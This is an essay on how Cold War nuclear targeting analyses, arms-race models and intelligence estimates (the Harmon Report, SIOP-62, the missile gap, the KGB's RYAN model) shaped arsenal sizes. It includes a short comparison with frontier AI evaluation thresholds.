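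A single successful prediction would usually be only weak evidence for one view over another. Suppose those who think warnings speed up development give a 60% chance that the Pentagon's next request for AI money will rise by more than a quarter, and those who think forecasts change little give it 30%. If the request does rise that much, someone who had considered the two views equally likely should favour the first by two to one. Several such results would be stronger evidence, but they still could not identify the cause. A request might have risen because a rival had just tested a new weapon.

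## Nuclear targeting analysis and the size of the arsenal

American nuclear planners left dated records that can show whether an analysis changed a decision. From the late 1940s they calculated how much damage an attack on the Soviet Union would do and how many weapons it would take. Almost all of this work stayed secret for decades and reached decision-makers through classified reports and briefings. It therefore provides little evidence about the effects of publishing a forecast of war, but it can help show whether governments go on to build the things counted in a model.

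Targeting analysis may affect the size of the arsenal, since requiring near-certain destruction of every target takes more weapons than requiring only an even chance. But officers may also decide which weapons they want first and then choose a method of analysis that calls for them.

### The Harmon Report

In October 1948 James Forrestal, the first US Secretary of Defense, faced spending billions of dollars on bombers and doubted that air power alone could win a war. He asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, whether the Air Force could get its atomic bombs to their targets and, if it could, how the bombs would affect the Soviet war effort and will to fight (Condit 1996, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1947-1949*). The chiefs gave the first question to the Air Force itself and the second to six officers, two from each service, under the Air Force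 general Hubert Harmon.

The war plan of the time called for atomic attacks on 70 urban areas in about 30 days. Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, assumed that every bomb would arrive, since delivery was outside their task. They studied seven groups of industries and services separately. They had hoped to compare the factories near each bomb with the total capacity of each industry, but American intelligence knew too little about most Soviet cities. For industry as a whole, they assumed that factories stand where people live, so wrecking a tenth of the country's urban area would wreck about a tenth of its industry.

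The area method implied severe damage to 20–30% of Soviet industry. After allowing for casualties, confusion and the dependence of factories on one another, the committee estimated a loss of 30–40% of industrial capacity, which repairs could partly restore. Oil would suffer more, with at least a 70% chance of severe damage to three-quarters of refining capacity. Up to 2.7 million people would die. The committee admitted that it had knowingly stated some of its percentages with unrealistic precision.

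It also estimated the results if only some of the bombs got through:

| Share of planned bombs delivered | Industry with at least light damage | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7% | 750,000 |
| 50% | 13% | 1.5 million |
| 75% | 20% | 2.25 million |
| 100% | 26% | 3 million |

(The figures are rounded, so the last row shows more deaths than the main estimate.) Each additional bomb adds as much damage as the one before. The table stops at the planned number of bombs, but a reader who wanted more damage would naturally conclude that the United States needed more bombs.

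The committee was much less hopeful about what the damage would achieve, and concluded that bombing alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its leaders' hold on the people. Bombing would confirm the government's propaganda for most Soviet citizens and make them more willing to fight. Soviet armies could still advance quickly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although fuel shortages would slow them later. Even so, the committee considered the atomic bomb the only means of rapidly damaging vital parts of the Soviet war economy, and urged every reasonable effort to prepare for delivering "the maximum numbers of atomic bombs to appropriate target systems".

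When the Joint Chiefs forwarded the report to the Secretary of Defense, they called the 30–40% figure a valid measure of overall damage and added that some industries would lose more. They wrote that the psychological effects were "not susceptible to a firm evaluation". The chiefs thus treated the finding against bombing as an opinion, though they accepted the one in its favour as a measurement. General Omar Bradley, one of the chiefs, found the report "maddeningly ambiguous", according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *The Formative Years, 1947-1950*.

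### The order for more bombs

In October 1949 President Harry Truman approved a large expansion of the factories that made material for atomic bombs. The Harmon Report supported such a decision, but the dates show that it did not start the process.

Before 1949 the chiefs based their requirements on what the factories could make. In December 1947 they asked for 400 bombs of the Nagasaki type by 1953, a number derived from expected uranium supplies and production schedules. Successful tests of new designs in the spring of 1948 suggested that mass production was possible. In December 1948, five months before Harmon's committee finished, the chiefs began to reconsider how many bombs they needed. Two weeks after Harmon's committee reported, the Pentagon's liaison committee for atomic energy asked the civilian Atomic Energy Commission for more material than its existing and authorised plants could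 produce.

The chiefs later justified the expansion by citing the test results, better use of raw materials, the failure to bring atomic energy under international control and growing American commitments abroad. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's history does not list the Harmon Report among their reasons. Truman approved the expansion on 19 October and asked for a copy of the report on 17 November, so reading it cannot have persuaded him.

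According to the same history, in June 1949 the chiefs mistakenly approved far too few bombs to use up the material that the liaison committee had just requested. The committee noticed but decided not to tell them. Some of its members worried that the chiefs would keep the smaller number and cut back the new factories.

In July 1949, Truman asked a special committee to consider, among other things, the calculations behind the military's new figures (*President Truman to the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council (Souers)*). But Condit records that Louis Johnson, Forrestal's successor, successfully contested the other members' right to review the basis of the chiefs' estimate. After approving the expansion, Truman asked how the extra bombs would fit into strategy. The chiefs replied that the bombs would not affect the current war plan and that their place in strategy was a matter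 for later.

In 1949 the US government ordered the capacity to make more bombs before anyone had worked out how to use them. At most, the Harmon Report encouraged the Joint Chiefs as they were settling their new requirement.

The study of delivery came later still, in January 1950, when another Pentagon group told Truman that the Air Force would lose 30–50% of its bombers and could carry out the planned offensive only in theory. This briefing had little direct impact either. Heavy losses could be a reason to distrust the plan or to buy more bombs and bombers, and the formula planners came to use builds in the second response.

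### Damage expectancy

Damage expectancy is the calculated probability that a planned nuclear attack destroys a given target to the required level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each weapon has a 0.8 chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 0.7 chance of destroying the target. One weapon then has a damage expectancy of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the target survives with probability 0.44. If weapons succeed or fail independently, n of them give

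damage expectancy = 1 − 0.44ⁿ

| Weapons per target | Damage expectancy | Weapons needed for 1,000 targets | Targets destroyed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 1,000 | 560 |
| 2 | 81% | 2,000 | 806 |
| 3 | 91% | 3,000 | 915 |
| 4 | 96% | 4,000 | 963 |
| 5 | 98% | 5,000 | 984 |

A 90% standard requires three weapons per target, and a 97% standard requires five. For 1,000 targets, raising the standard from 90% to 97% requires 2,000 more weapons and destroys only about 69 more targets. The formula cannot show whether destroying those targets is worth the extra weapons, so someone has to choose the standard. That choice can affect the size of the force more than any fact about the enemy.

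The formula also assumes that each weapon's chance of destroying the target is independent of the others. If the target is not where the map places it, all five weapons will miss, so the true chance of destroying it is lower than the formula gives. Other simplifications can lead planners to underestimate the damage. A planner who considers targets one at a time may not count the destruction of a factory by a bomb meant for a nearby airfield, and may assign additional weapons to the factory.

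### The first integrated war plan

Until 1960 the Air Force, the Navy and regional commanders made separate nuclear plans, which often covered the same targets. President Eisenhower then approved the writing of a single plan at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's nuclear bomber and missile force. The resulting plan, SIOP-62, was the first Single Integrated Operational Plan and among the government's most closely guarded secrets. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the plan called for one enormous attack on the cities, industry and armed forces of the Soviet Union, China and their allies.

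In "The Origins of Overkill" (1983), the historian David Alan Rosenberg reconstructed how the planners selected about 2,600 installations and grouped them into roughly 1,050 aim points. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) also gives an estimate of 104 million Chinese deaths. It cites Rosenberg's evidence that the planners sought up to 97% assurance of destroying the first 200 aim points. With the invented probabilities above, that standard would require 1,000 weapons, while a 90% standard would require 600.

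A bomb of about 20 kilotons devastated Nagasaki in 1945. Under SIOP-62's rules, a Russian city of the same size would receive three 80-kiloton weapons, according to the National Security Archive.

Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, studied the plan in Omaha in late 1960. He and Navy leaders criticised its overkill, which they attributed largely to the planning rules. The rules required very high levels of damage, and the planners counted only damage from blast, leaving out fire and radioactive fallout. The Navy had a stake in the matter because its new missile submarines competed with SAC for money, but the criticisms still deserve weight because Kistiakowsky had no such stake. Eisenhower later reportedly said that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me", yet he approved it before leaving office.

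The next administration soon had an alternative. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a memo prepared during the Berlin crisis, summarises a proposal by the White House adviser Carl Kaysen for a small surprise attack on the Soviet Union's intercontinental forces. Kaysen's plan used the same weapons against the same enemy, so it was smaller because he chose a different aim. *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's official briefing from the same month, describes the plan's purpose as "the optimum employment of the US atomic delivery forces". Planners with those instructions start from the force they have and look for the best use of all of it.

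### Blast without fire

In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden examined why American planners for decades calculated blast damage but left out fire damage. A large nuclear explosion can ignite buildings far beyond the area its blast would wreck, and the separate fires can merge into one. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) introduces an article in which Eden works through the case of a 300-kiloton bomb exploding above the Pentagon.

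Eden argues that planners left out fire damage because organisations get better at the problems they have already chosen to solve. In the Second World War, American air planners concentrated on destroying particular factories with high explosives, so they hired people who understood blast and collected data on it. The same kind of expertise shaped the study of nuclear damage. Fire seemed too dependent on weather and building materials to predict, so nobody funded the research that might have made it predictable, and the lack of knowledge became a reason to keep leaving it out. By the early 1990s researchers had developed methods of predicting fire damage, but the government did not adopt them for its war plans.

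Leaving fire out of damage calculations could greatly increase the number of weapons required. Suppose counting fire raised a weapon's chance of destroying its target from 0.7 to 0.95. With the same 0.8 chance of arrival, damage expectancy for one weapon would rise from 56% to 76%. Two weapons instead of three would then meet a 90% standard, and three instead of five would meet a 97% standard. Fire makes little difference for missile silos and other hardened targets, so the reduction would apply mainly to factories, bases and cities. The arsenal would shrink only if planners did not assign the spare weapons to additional targets.

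Harmon's committee assumed that, on average, fire would devastate about the same area as structural damage. The Air Force complained that this left out much of the destruction, and called for revisions. In 1949 the services were disputing whether strategic bombing worked, so counting more fire damage would have helped the Air Force. Once the dispute was about how many weapons to buy, the Air Force benefited more from leaving fire out. This history is consistent with the Air Force choosing its method out of self-interest, but also with Eden's account, because the routine for calculating blast continued whether or not it helped the Air Force.

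### Assured destruction

Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, used a damage model to limit the arsenal. He defined "assured destruction" as the ability to absorb a Soviet attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. In 1965 he suggested that unacceptable damage meant killing a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and destroying about two-thirds of industry. By 1968 he had lowered the levels to between a fifth and a quarter of the population and half of industry. McNamara gave these figures in annual statements to Congress, so they were public, unlike the other nuclear analyses here.

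His officials also calculated how the damage would grow with the size of the attack. Alain Enthoven, who had run McNamara's systems analysis office, and Wayne Smith reprinted the results in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971):

| One-megaton warheads delivered (or equivalent) | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
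| 800 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 47% | 77% |

The curve flattens because the first warheads go to the largest cities, leaving less for later ones to destroy. Going from 400 to 800 warheads raises deaths by nine percentage points and industrial damage by one. McNamara argued that such gains were not worth their cost, and used the argument to refuse requests for more missiles. Some Air Force leaders had wanted several times as many Minuteman missiles as the 1,000 he finally allowed.

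Harmon's straight line and McNamara's curve both measured damage to Soviet cities and industry, but they supported opposite conclusions about whether to add weapons. Neither showed what would deter Soviet leaders. McNamara based his damage levels more on where the curve flattened than on evidence of how much loss those leaders would tolerate.

The cap was also weaker than it looked. McNamara had settled much of the missile programme before he made assured destruction the official measure, so the curve did more to defend the limit than to set it. The war plans still aimed many weapons at military targets, which assured destruction did not count. And if Soviet missile defences might stop many of the warheads, the standard required more of them. McNamara's Pentagon used this possibility to justify missiles that carried several warheads each. The number of missiles stayed level in the 1970s while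 the number of strategic warheads more than doubled.

### Methods chosen to fit the weapons

Rosenberg's history, and Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), support a less flattering explanation of the high requirements. In both accounts, SAC controlled much of the information about targets, set demanding standards and presented the results as a military necessity. Burr's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* quotes a critic who said that SAC's people wanted to "overkill, overkill" because doing so had built up SAC's prestige and "created the need for more forces, for a larger budget".

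The size of the stockpile gives this explanation some support. Declassified Pentagon figures show that the United States had about 300 nuclear weapons in 1950 and more than 18,000 in 1960. Almost all of that growth came before SIOP-62 was written, so the plan's rules cannot have caused it, although SAC's earlier calculations may have contributed. The liaison committee's silence in 1949 is more direct evidence, because officials preferred the larger of two inconsistent figures and hid the inconsistency from the people entitled to choose.

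But a method can have effects that its inventors did not intend. Once a 97% standard is in the guidance, a later planner with no interest in SAC's budget will still calculate that five weapons are necessary. Rivals can also turn a measure against the people who benefit from it, as McNamara did when he moved the argument from the number of targets to the percentage of damage. SAC, the Navy and McNamara's civilians fought persistently over the rules for calculating damage, which would be hard to explain if damage models were only excuses.

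### The target reviews of 1989 to 1991

A good test would be to change the targeting rules and see whether the arsenal shrinks. Something close to this happened at the end of the Cold War, as Kaplan describes in *The Bomb* (2020). In 1989 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney backed a thorough civilian review of the war plan, led by the Pentagon official Franklin Miller. Earlier officials had issued general guidance and seldom checked how SAC's planners turned it into targets. Miller's team examined the targets themselves and found hundreds of warheads aimed at the Moscow area alone. In Kaplan's account, the planners explained that they assigned the weapons they were given without working out how many the country needed.

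The reviewers questioned the required levels of damage and the practice of attacking many parts of the same military system when destroying a few would disable it. General Lee Butler, who took command of SAC in early 1991, went through the target list himself and removed thousands of targets, including many in Eastern European countries that were no longer Soviet allies. Kaplan reports that the calculated requirement for strategic weapons fell from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. The whole American stockpile, including short-range weapons, fell from about 22,000 in 1989 to about 11,000 in 1994.

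The reviews did not cause all of these changes. The Warsaw Pact and then the Soviet Union collapsed, arms control treaties set new limits, and in September 1991 President George H. W. Bush withdrew most short-range nuclear weapons, which the strategic plan did not cover. These events would probably have led to large cuts under any targeting rules. Whole countries also came off the target list because the world had changed, whatever method the planners used.

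Still, the civilian review began before the Berlin Wall fell, and some of the excess it found was unrelated to Soviet strength. If several dozen warheads are aimed at a site that a few would destroy, most are unnecessary however strong the enemy is. Most likely, the end of the Cold War made leaders willing to cut, and they learned from the reviews how far they could go while still meeting their stated aims. Without new rules, SAC could have kept showing on paper that cuts on this scale would leave essential targets uncovered. Changing the rules also required people with the authority to inspect the calculations, an authority Truman's special committee lacked in 1949.

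### AI evaluation thresholds

Developers of frontier AI test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. Many promise stronger safeguards or a delayed release if the results cross a threshold. These tests share some arithmetic with damage expectancy. If a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, an evaluator may consider it unreliable and place it below the threshold. But an attacker who can try 45 times has a 90% chance of at least one success, provided the attempts are independent and failures do the attacker no harm. A threshold therefore means little unless it specifies how many attempts the attacker gets.

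Omissions from an analysis can also favour building in both fields. Planners who omitted fire underestimated what each weapon could do and so asked for more weapons. Evaluators who test a model without the software tools that real users would give it may underestimate the danger and so allow its release. In both cases the analysts may work for the organisation that wants to build. That makes it hard to apply Chauncey Starr's rule for civilian nuclear power, that specialists measure the risk and society decides how much to accept, inside a company.

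In nuclear planning, however, a higher required damage expectancy meant buying more weapons, whereas a lower limit on dangerous ability in an AI safety policy means more safeguards and fewer releases, so excessive caution slows development. Outsiders also have a better chance to object in time, because companies publish many of their thresholds and test results, while Kistiakowsky needed the president's backing to examine SIOP-62. The nuclear pattern would return if a defence ministry made the same test score a purchasing requirement, because falling short would then be a reason to spend more on a system.

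## Arms-race models and estimates of enemy strength

American war planners calculated how many weapons they needed to destroy a list of Soviet targets. Political leaders also wanted to know what weapons the Soviet Union had and what it would build next. An estimate of a rival's weapons can affect how many the rival builds. If a country overestimates its rival and builds weapons in response, the rival may build more too and end up stronger than if the estimate had been accurate.

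### Richardson's equations

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker, first tried to express the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, presents the result as a pair of equations for the armaments x and y of two hostile countries:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here dx/dt is the rate at which the first country's armaments grow. The rival's armaments speed up this growth, and k measures how strongly the country reacts to them. The burden of its own armaments slows the growth, and a measures this fatigue. The constant g stands for grievances, which would make the country arm even if its rival had no weapons. In the second equation, l, b and h are the rival's equivalents of k, a and g.

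Armaments settle at a steady level if fatigue outweighs reaction (ab > kl). If reaction is stronger (kl > ab), both arsenals can grow exponentially. Richardson thought this growth could lead to war, though Smith points out that it could also lead to bankruptcy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a and b are 2 and g and h are 10. The reactions k and l start at 1, and frightening estimates then raise them:

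| First country's reaction (k) | Rival's reaction (l) | First country settles at | Rival settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 14 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 1.9 | 1.9 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 or more | 2 or more | No limit | No limit |

In the second row, only the first country has become more fearful, but both end up with more weapons. Near the limit, a small increase in fear has a very large effect.

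An estimate can also be too high without making either country react more strongly to each weapon. Suppose k and l stay at 1, but the first country's analysts keep reporting that the rival has 20 units when it has 10. The first country then settles at 15 units, and the rival, which counts them correctly, settles at 12.5. For any reported figure e, the rival ends up with 7.5 + 0.25e units. This is a reaction function for a quantity of weapons instead of a probability. Only an estimate of 10 matches the rival's resulting total. A report of 20 moves the rival a quarter of the way from 10 to 20, so the report remains too high.

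Richardson did not think governments had to behave like this, and wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The countries in his model never calculate what would be best for them, unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race. They also never decide to start a war, so anyone who uses the model to predict war needs a separate argument for that step.

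Richardson tested the model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, and took the exponential growth in spending as support. But spending can also grow this way because of pressure from a country's own arms industry, or because both sides fear a third country. Richardson also noted that other conflicts had begun without an arms race. Smith concludes that later studies offer limited evidence for stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan seemed to react to each other's spending between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

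The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas rejected the whole idea of action and reaction as "highly dubious, if not completely false". In his view, the history of individual weapons shows that domestic armaments policy drives them. An older essay reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2021) objects more narrowly. It accepts that Washington and Moscow watched each other's weapons programmes "almost desperately" but denies that this attention amounted to an arms race.

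Mathematicians have since added delays to the model, because weapons take years to order and build. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) also accounts for propaganda. Delays matter when an estimate of enemy strength is wrong, because a government may discover the mistake only after it has ordered the weapons.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November a committee first chaired by Rowan Gaither gave President Eisenhower a secret report warning that a surprise missile attack might soon be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground. The committee recommended raising the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600 and building fallout shelters across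 the country. Eisenhower rejected most of the recommendations, but the report's main conclusions leaked to the press within weeks.

In December the US intelligence agencies estimated, also in secret, that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. An internal review from 1968, filed in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), records how the estimates fell. In February 1960 the agencies expected 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961 they put the actual number at 10 to 25, and they later lowered even that. The correction depended on new reconnaissance, above all from the U-2 spy plane and the Corona satellites, whose role Bird (2013) describes in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

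The agencies had good information about Soviet missile tests but very little about production. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" in a draft briefing of February 1961. He added that his analysts would have preferred to give no numbers but felt the threat was too important for them to refuse. American cameras could not cover most of the Soviet Union, so the analysts did not take not seeing missiles as a sign that there were few.

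American analysts also filled gaps in their knowledge with their own country's experience. Forecasts that the Soviet Union would build 500 missiles a year were extrapolated from what American industry could do, according to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022). British analysts estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately from much the same raw intelligence, so the evidence alone does not explain the American error.

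The estimates were secret, but politicians and journalists used their broad conclusions in public. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that the "gap" came from comparing the missiles the United States had scheduled with those the Soviet Union was thought likely to have. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistaken belief in a gap by boasting about his missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in the 1960 presidential election.

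In February 1961 McNamara, the new defence secretary, told reporters that he saw no missile gap. The White House disowned the remark. In March Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and for twice the capacity to produce Minuteman ICBMs. Six months later the intelligence agencies sharply lowered their estimates of Soviet missile strength, but the build-up continued, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen.

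McNamara later said that the United States would have built a smaller force if it had known what the Soviet Union was planning. This is direct testimony that the estimates influenced the build-up, though he had reason to present an expensive surplus as an honest mistake. Pressure from Congress and the Air Force would probably have produced a large force in any case.

The Soviet side is harder to establish. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that America was far ahead. A year later Khrushchev tried to put medium-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs, and had to withdraw them. The Soviet ICBM force then grew from about 200 in 1964–65 to 570 in mid-1967, and overtook the American one around 1970.

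The Soviet lead therefore arrived almost a decade late, after the United States had built the missiles meant to prevent it. This sequence fits Richardson's model, but it would also make sense if Soviet leaders were determined to match the United States after their humiliation in Cuba, or had always intended to build a large force once they had a better missile. American analysts later concluded that in 1958 the Soviet Union had chosen to deploy only a few of its cumbersome first ICBMs while it developed their successors. That decision came before Kennedy's build-up, so some of the later Soviet growth would probably have happened without it.

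### Estimates that were too low

After the missile gap, many critics of American policy assumed that the Pentagon always exaggerated Soviet strength and that its exaggerations drove the arms race. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested the first assumption. He collected 51 predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers from the defence secretary's annual statements between 1962 and 1971, and compared them with what the Soviet Union had deployed by the predicted dates. The exact numbers had been secret until shortly before he wrote.

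Each prediction gave a low and a high figure. The low figure never exceeded the true number, the midpoint exceeded it only twice, and the high figure reached it only nine times.

| Soviet weapon | Predictions | Average low figure as a share of the true number | Average middle figure | Average high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 11 | 53% | 67% | 80% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 64% | 74% | 84% |
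| Heavy bombers | 14 | 85% | 91% | 98% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 67% | 77% | 87% |

These totals make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because they include missiles that the Soviet Union had already built or begun when the forecasters made their predictions. The Soviet Union added about three times as many new ICBMs as the middle of the range had implied. Wohlstetter thought that embarrassment over the missile gap had led officials to make estimates that were too low. Many of them also believed that the Soviet Union needed only enough missiles to destroy a few American cities, and so would not want more. He added that the missile gap itself was partly an error about the type of missile, since the agencies had underestimated the number of medium-range missiles that could reach Europe by roughly as much as they had overestimated the number of ICBMs.

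Wohlstetter also denied that an overestimate must lead to a larger arsenal. A government that expects an overwhelming threat may decide that competing is pointless, and one that underestimates a threat may start an ambitious programme because success looks affordable. He criticized a 1958 study whose authors imagined that 4,000 Western launchers would lead the Soviet Union to build 50,000 to 60,000 missiles, and the West then to build half a million. At the prices of the time, half a million missiles would have cost more than the American economy produced in a year, and any government would have preferred to spend the money on something else long before reaching that number.

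The errors in the 51 predictions are not independent, because the same department forecast the same few forces every year and could repeat one misjudgement many times. A critic in The New York Review of Books replied that over twenty years the Soviet threat had seldom exceeded the intelligence agencies' "worst case", and that pessimists in Washington treated such cases as probable. This reply is weak for launcher numbers in the 1960s, since the defence secretary had said that his high figures exceeded the agencies' highest. It is stronger for weapon quality. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), by the physicist Pavel Podvig, shows that in the 1970s the United States seriously overestimated what Soviet ICBMs could do.

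Wohlstetter's numbers refute the claim that American officials always overestimated Soviet forces, and they count against a simple arms-race spiral. The Soviet Union more than doubled its ICBMs between 1967 and 1972 while the United States added none. But estimates may have influenced what the United States built. If officials believed each year that the Soviet build-up was about to slow, they had less reason to order more launchers. Richardson's equations would also predict fewer American weapons after an underestimate. The United States did respond to the build-up by putting several warheads on each missile.

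### McNamara's speech and the 1972 treaty

Richardson's idea also became an argument for restraint. In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, McNamara said an "action-reaction phenomenon" fuelled the arms race, as each side built against what the other might do and the other reacted. He argued mainly against a "thick" missile defence of American cities. He said the Soviet Union would add missiles until it could again destroy those cities, so America would spend about $40 billion and be no safer. In the same speech, however, he announced a "thin" defence, which he justified mainly by the threat from China.

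The theory's author hoped to prevent the missile buildup it predicted. If both governments believed that defences would provoke more missiles, they could agree not to build the defences. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors each. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site.

There is good evidence that the theory influenced the treaty. Its preamble states that limits on missile defence "would be a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms", which is almost exactly McNamara's argument. When President Johnson and McNamara put the case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967, Kosygin defended missile defence as the more moral kind of weapon. Over the following years American scientists pressed the argument on Soviet colleagues at private conferences, and by 1972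 Moscow had accepted limits.

Both governments also had more ordinary reasons to sign. Missile defences were expensive and worked badly, and Americans living near the proposed sites objected to them. In 1969 President Nixon's version survived in the US Senate only because the vice president broke a tie. Soviet leaders had reason to fear that American technology would win a race to build defences, and Nixon wanted something to trade for limits on Soviet missiles. A government with these motives could have signed the treaty without believing in action and reaction, and then used the theory to explain its decision. The theory probably mattered most by giving the two sides a shared reason to treat defensive weapons as dangerous, an idea few people find obvious.

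Despite that hope, the 1972 agreements left both countries free to put several warheads on each missile, which allowed the Soviet Union to increase its number of warheads substantially, as Podvig describes. McNamara's defenders can answer that thick defences would have led to even more warheads. Nobody can check this, but it is plausible, because the Pentagon had already cited the prospect of Soviet defences to justify its own multiple warheads.

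### A computer that scored the balance of power

In the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security service, began using a secret computer model to judge whether the United States might launch a surprise nuclear attack. The model was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack" (VRYAN in some documents). The most detailed American account of it was *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviewed intelligence for the president. This study was also secret, but the US government later released it with parts blacked out.

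The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. They therefore measured the two countries' relative strength, using a database of 40,000 weighted items about economic, military and political power. According to the Board, the items reflected the factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. The model fixed American power at 100 and gave the Soviet Union a score on the same scale:

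| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The calculated score by 1984 |
| Below 40 | Dangerously inferior |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the armed forces were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The Board also relayed a claim, partly blacked out, that the Soviet Union would then attack first within a few weeks. The Board found no evidence that the model was tied to military plans, and could not tell how much the scores influenced the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee.

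The score was a ratio because the model fixed American power at 100. If American power grew by a third while Soviet power stayed the same, a Soviet score of 60 would fall to 45, even though the United States might have no intention of attacking. Any American growth counted as a sign of danger because the model's designers had assumed from the start that superiority was linked to attack. The Board suspected that a single number from a computer appealed to the Politburo because nearly all its members had trained as engineers.

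### Reports made to order

From 1981 the KGB supplemented the model with a worldwide search for signs of an attack. That May the KGB's head, Yuri Andropov, told a conference of senior officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. Memories of Hitler's surprise invasion in 1941 influenced the programme, according to a CIA (1997) study. KGB officers abroad had to watch government buildings, military bases, banks, blood donation and slaughterhouses. By 1986 the list had grown to 292 indicators. *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer) describes the complete list, which included the White House car park and the treatment of important documents at the US National Archives.

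A long checklist almost guarantees false alarms. If each of 292 indicators independently had a 1% chance of looking suspicious in a given month for some innocent reason, there would be about a 95% chance of at least one false alarm that month, and three would be normal. An analyst needs to know how many signs appear in an ordinary month before treating a few of them as a warning. Schaefer and colleagues found that the officers struggled to identify the key indicators, and the surviving files do not show how many signs would have counted as a prediction of attack.

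The reporting rules made this worse. From February 1983 the KGB's offices in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, whether or not they had anything new. Officers in London doubted that an attack was coming but sent whatever fitted the list. Moscow praised one report, about a local campaign for blood donors, as especially interesting. The London office also read about a cruise missile exercise in a British newspaper and reported it to Moscow in a top-priority cable. Officers usually named no specific source, so readers in Moscow could not easily see how weak the reports were.

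The Board called the result "a self-reinforcing cycle" in which worried leaders demanded more reports, and these worried them further. In terms of Richardson's model, the officers were inflating the estimate of the rival, and that estimate also determined what they looked for next. Most of what is known about the London office comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for Britain, so it may not apply to other offices.

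Soviet leaders created RYAN because they were already worried. The Soviet armed forces also had reasons independent of RYAN to shorten their reaction times. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which the Soviets calculated would cut the warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. RYAN may therefore have increased a fear that the missiles would have caused anyway.

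### The Able Archer exercise

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. That year they tried new procedures and simulated a move through every stage of alert. Soviet commanders suspended nearly all flights by some of their air forces from 4 to 10 November, apparently to have more aircraft ready for combat. They also moved nuclear weapons to the units that would deliver them and flew more than 36 intelligence missions, far more than during earlier Able Archer exercises.

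In 1984 US intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of war, and dismissed their statements to the contrary as propaganda. Six years later the Board disagreed, concluding that in 1983 the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". American officers in Europe had seen signs of the Soviet alert but did not raise their own forces' alert level. The Board praised their instinct, since they had been given no guidance.

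Historians who have used archives in the former Soviet bloc are more sceptical. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) argues that Soviet leaders never considered a pre-emptive strike and that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" during the exercise. In July 1981, two months after his alarming speech to the KGB, Andropov privately told the head of East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, that the United States was preparing for war but "not willing to start a war". The Stasi, the KGB's most important partner, did not begin systematic work on RYAN until 1985. On the day Able Archer began, an East German general reported that a senior KGB officer had told the Stasi that Moscow had not yet made any central decisions about the programme.

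Others doubted the alarm much earlier. In December 1983, CIA analysts thought Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war, according to an analysis published by the National Security Archive. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2021) quotes Bud McFarlane, President Reagan's former national security adviser, recalling that Reagan had seen Gordievsky's reports as part of a Soviet campaign against the new missiles.

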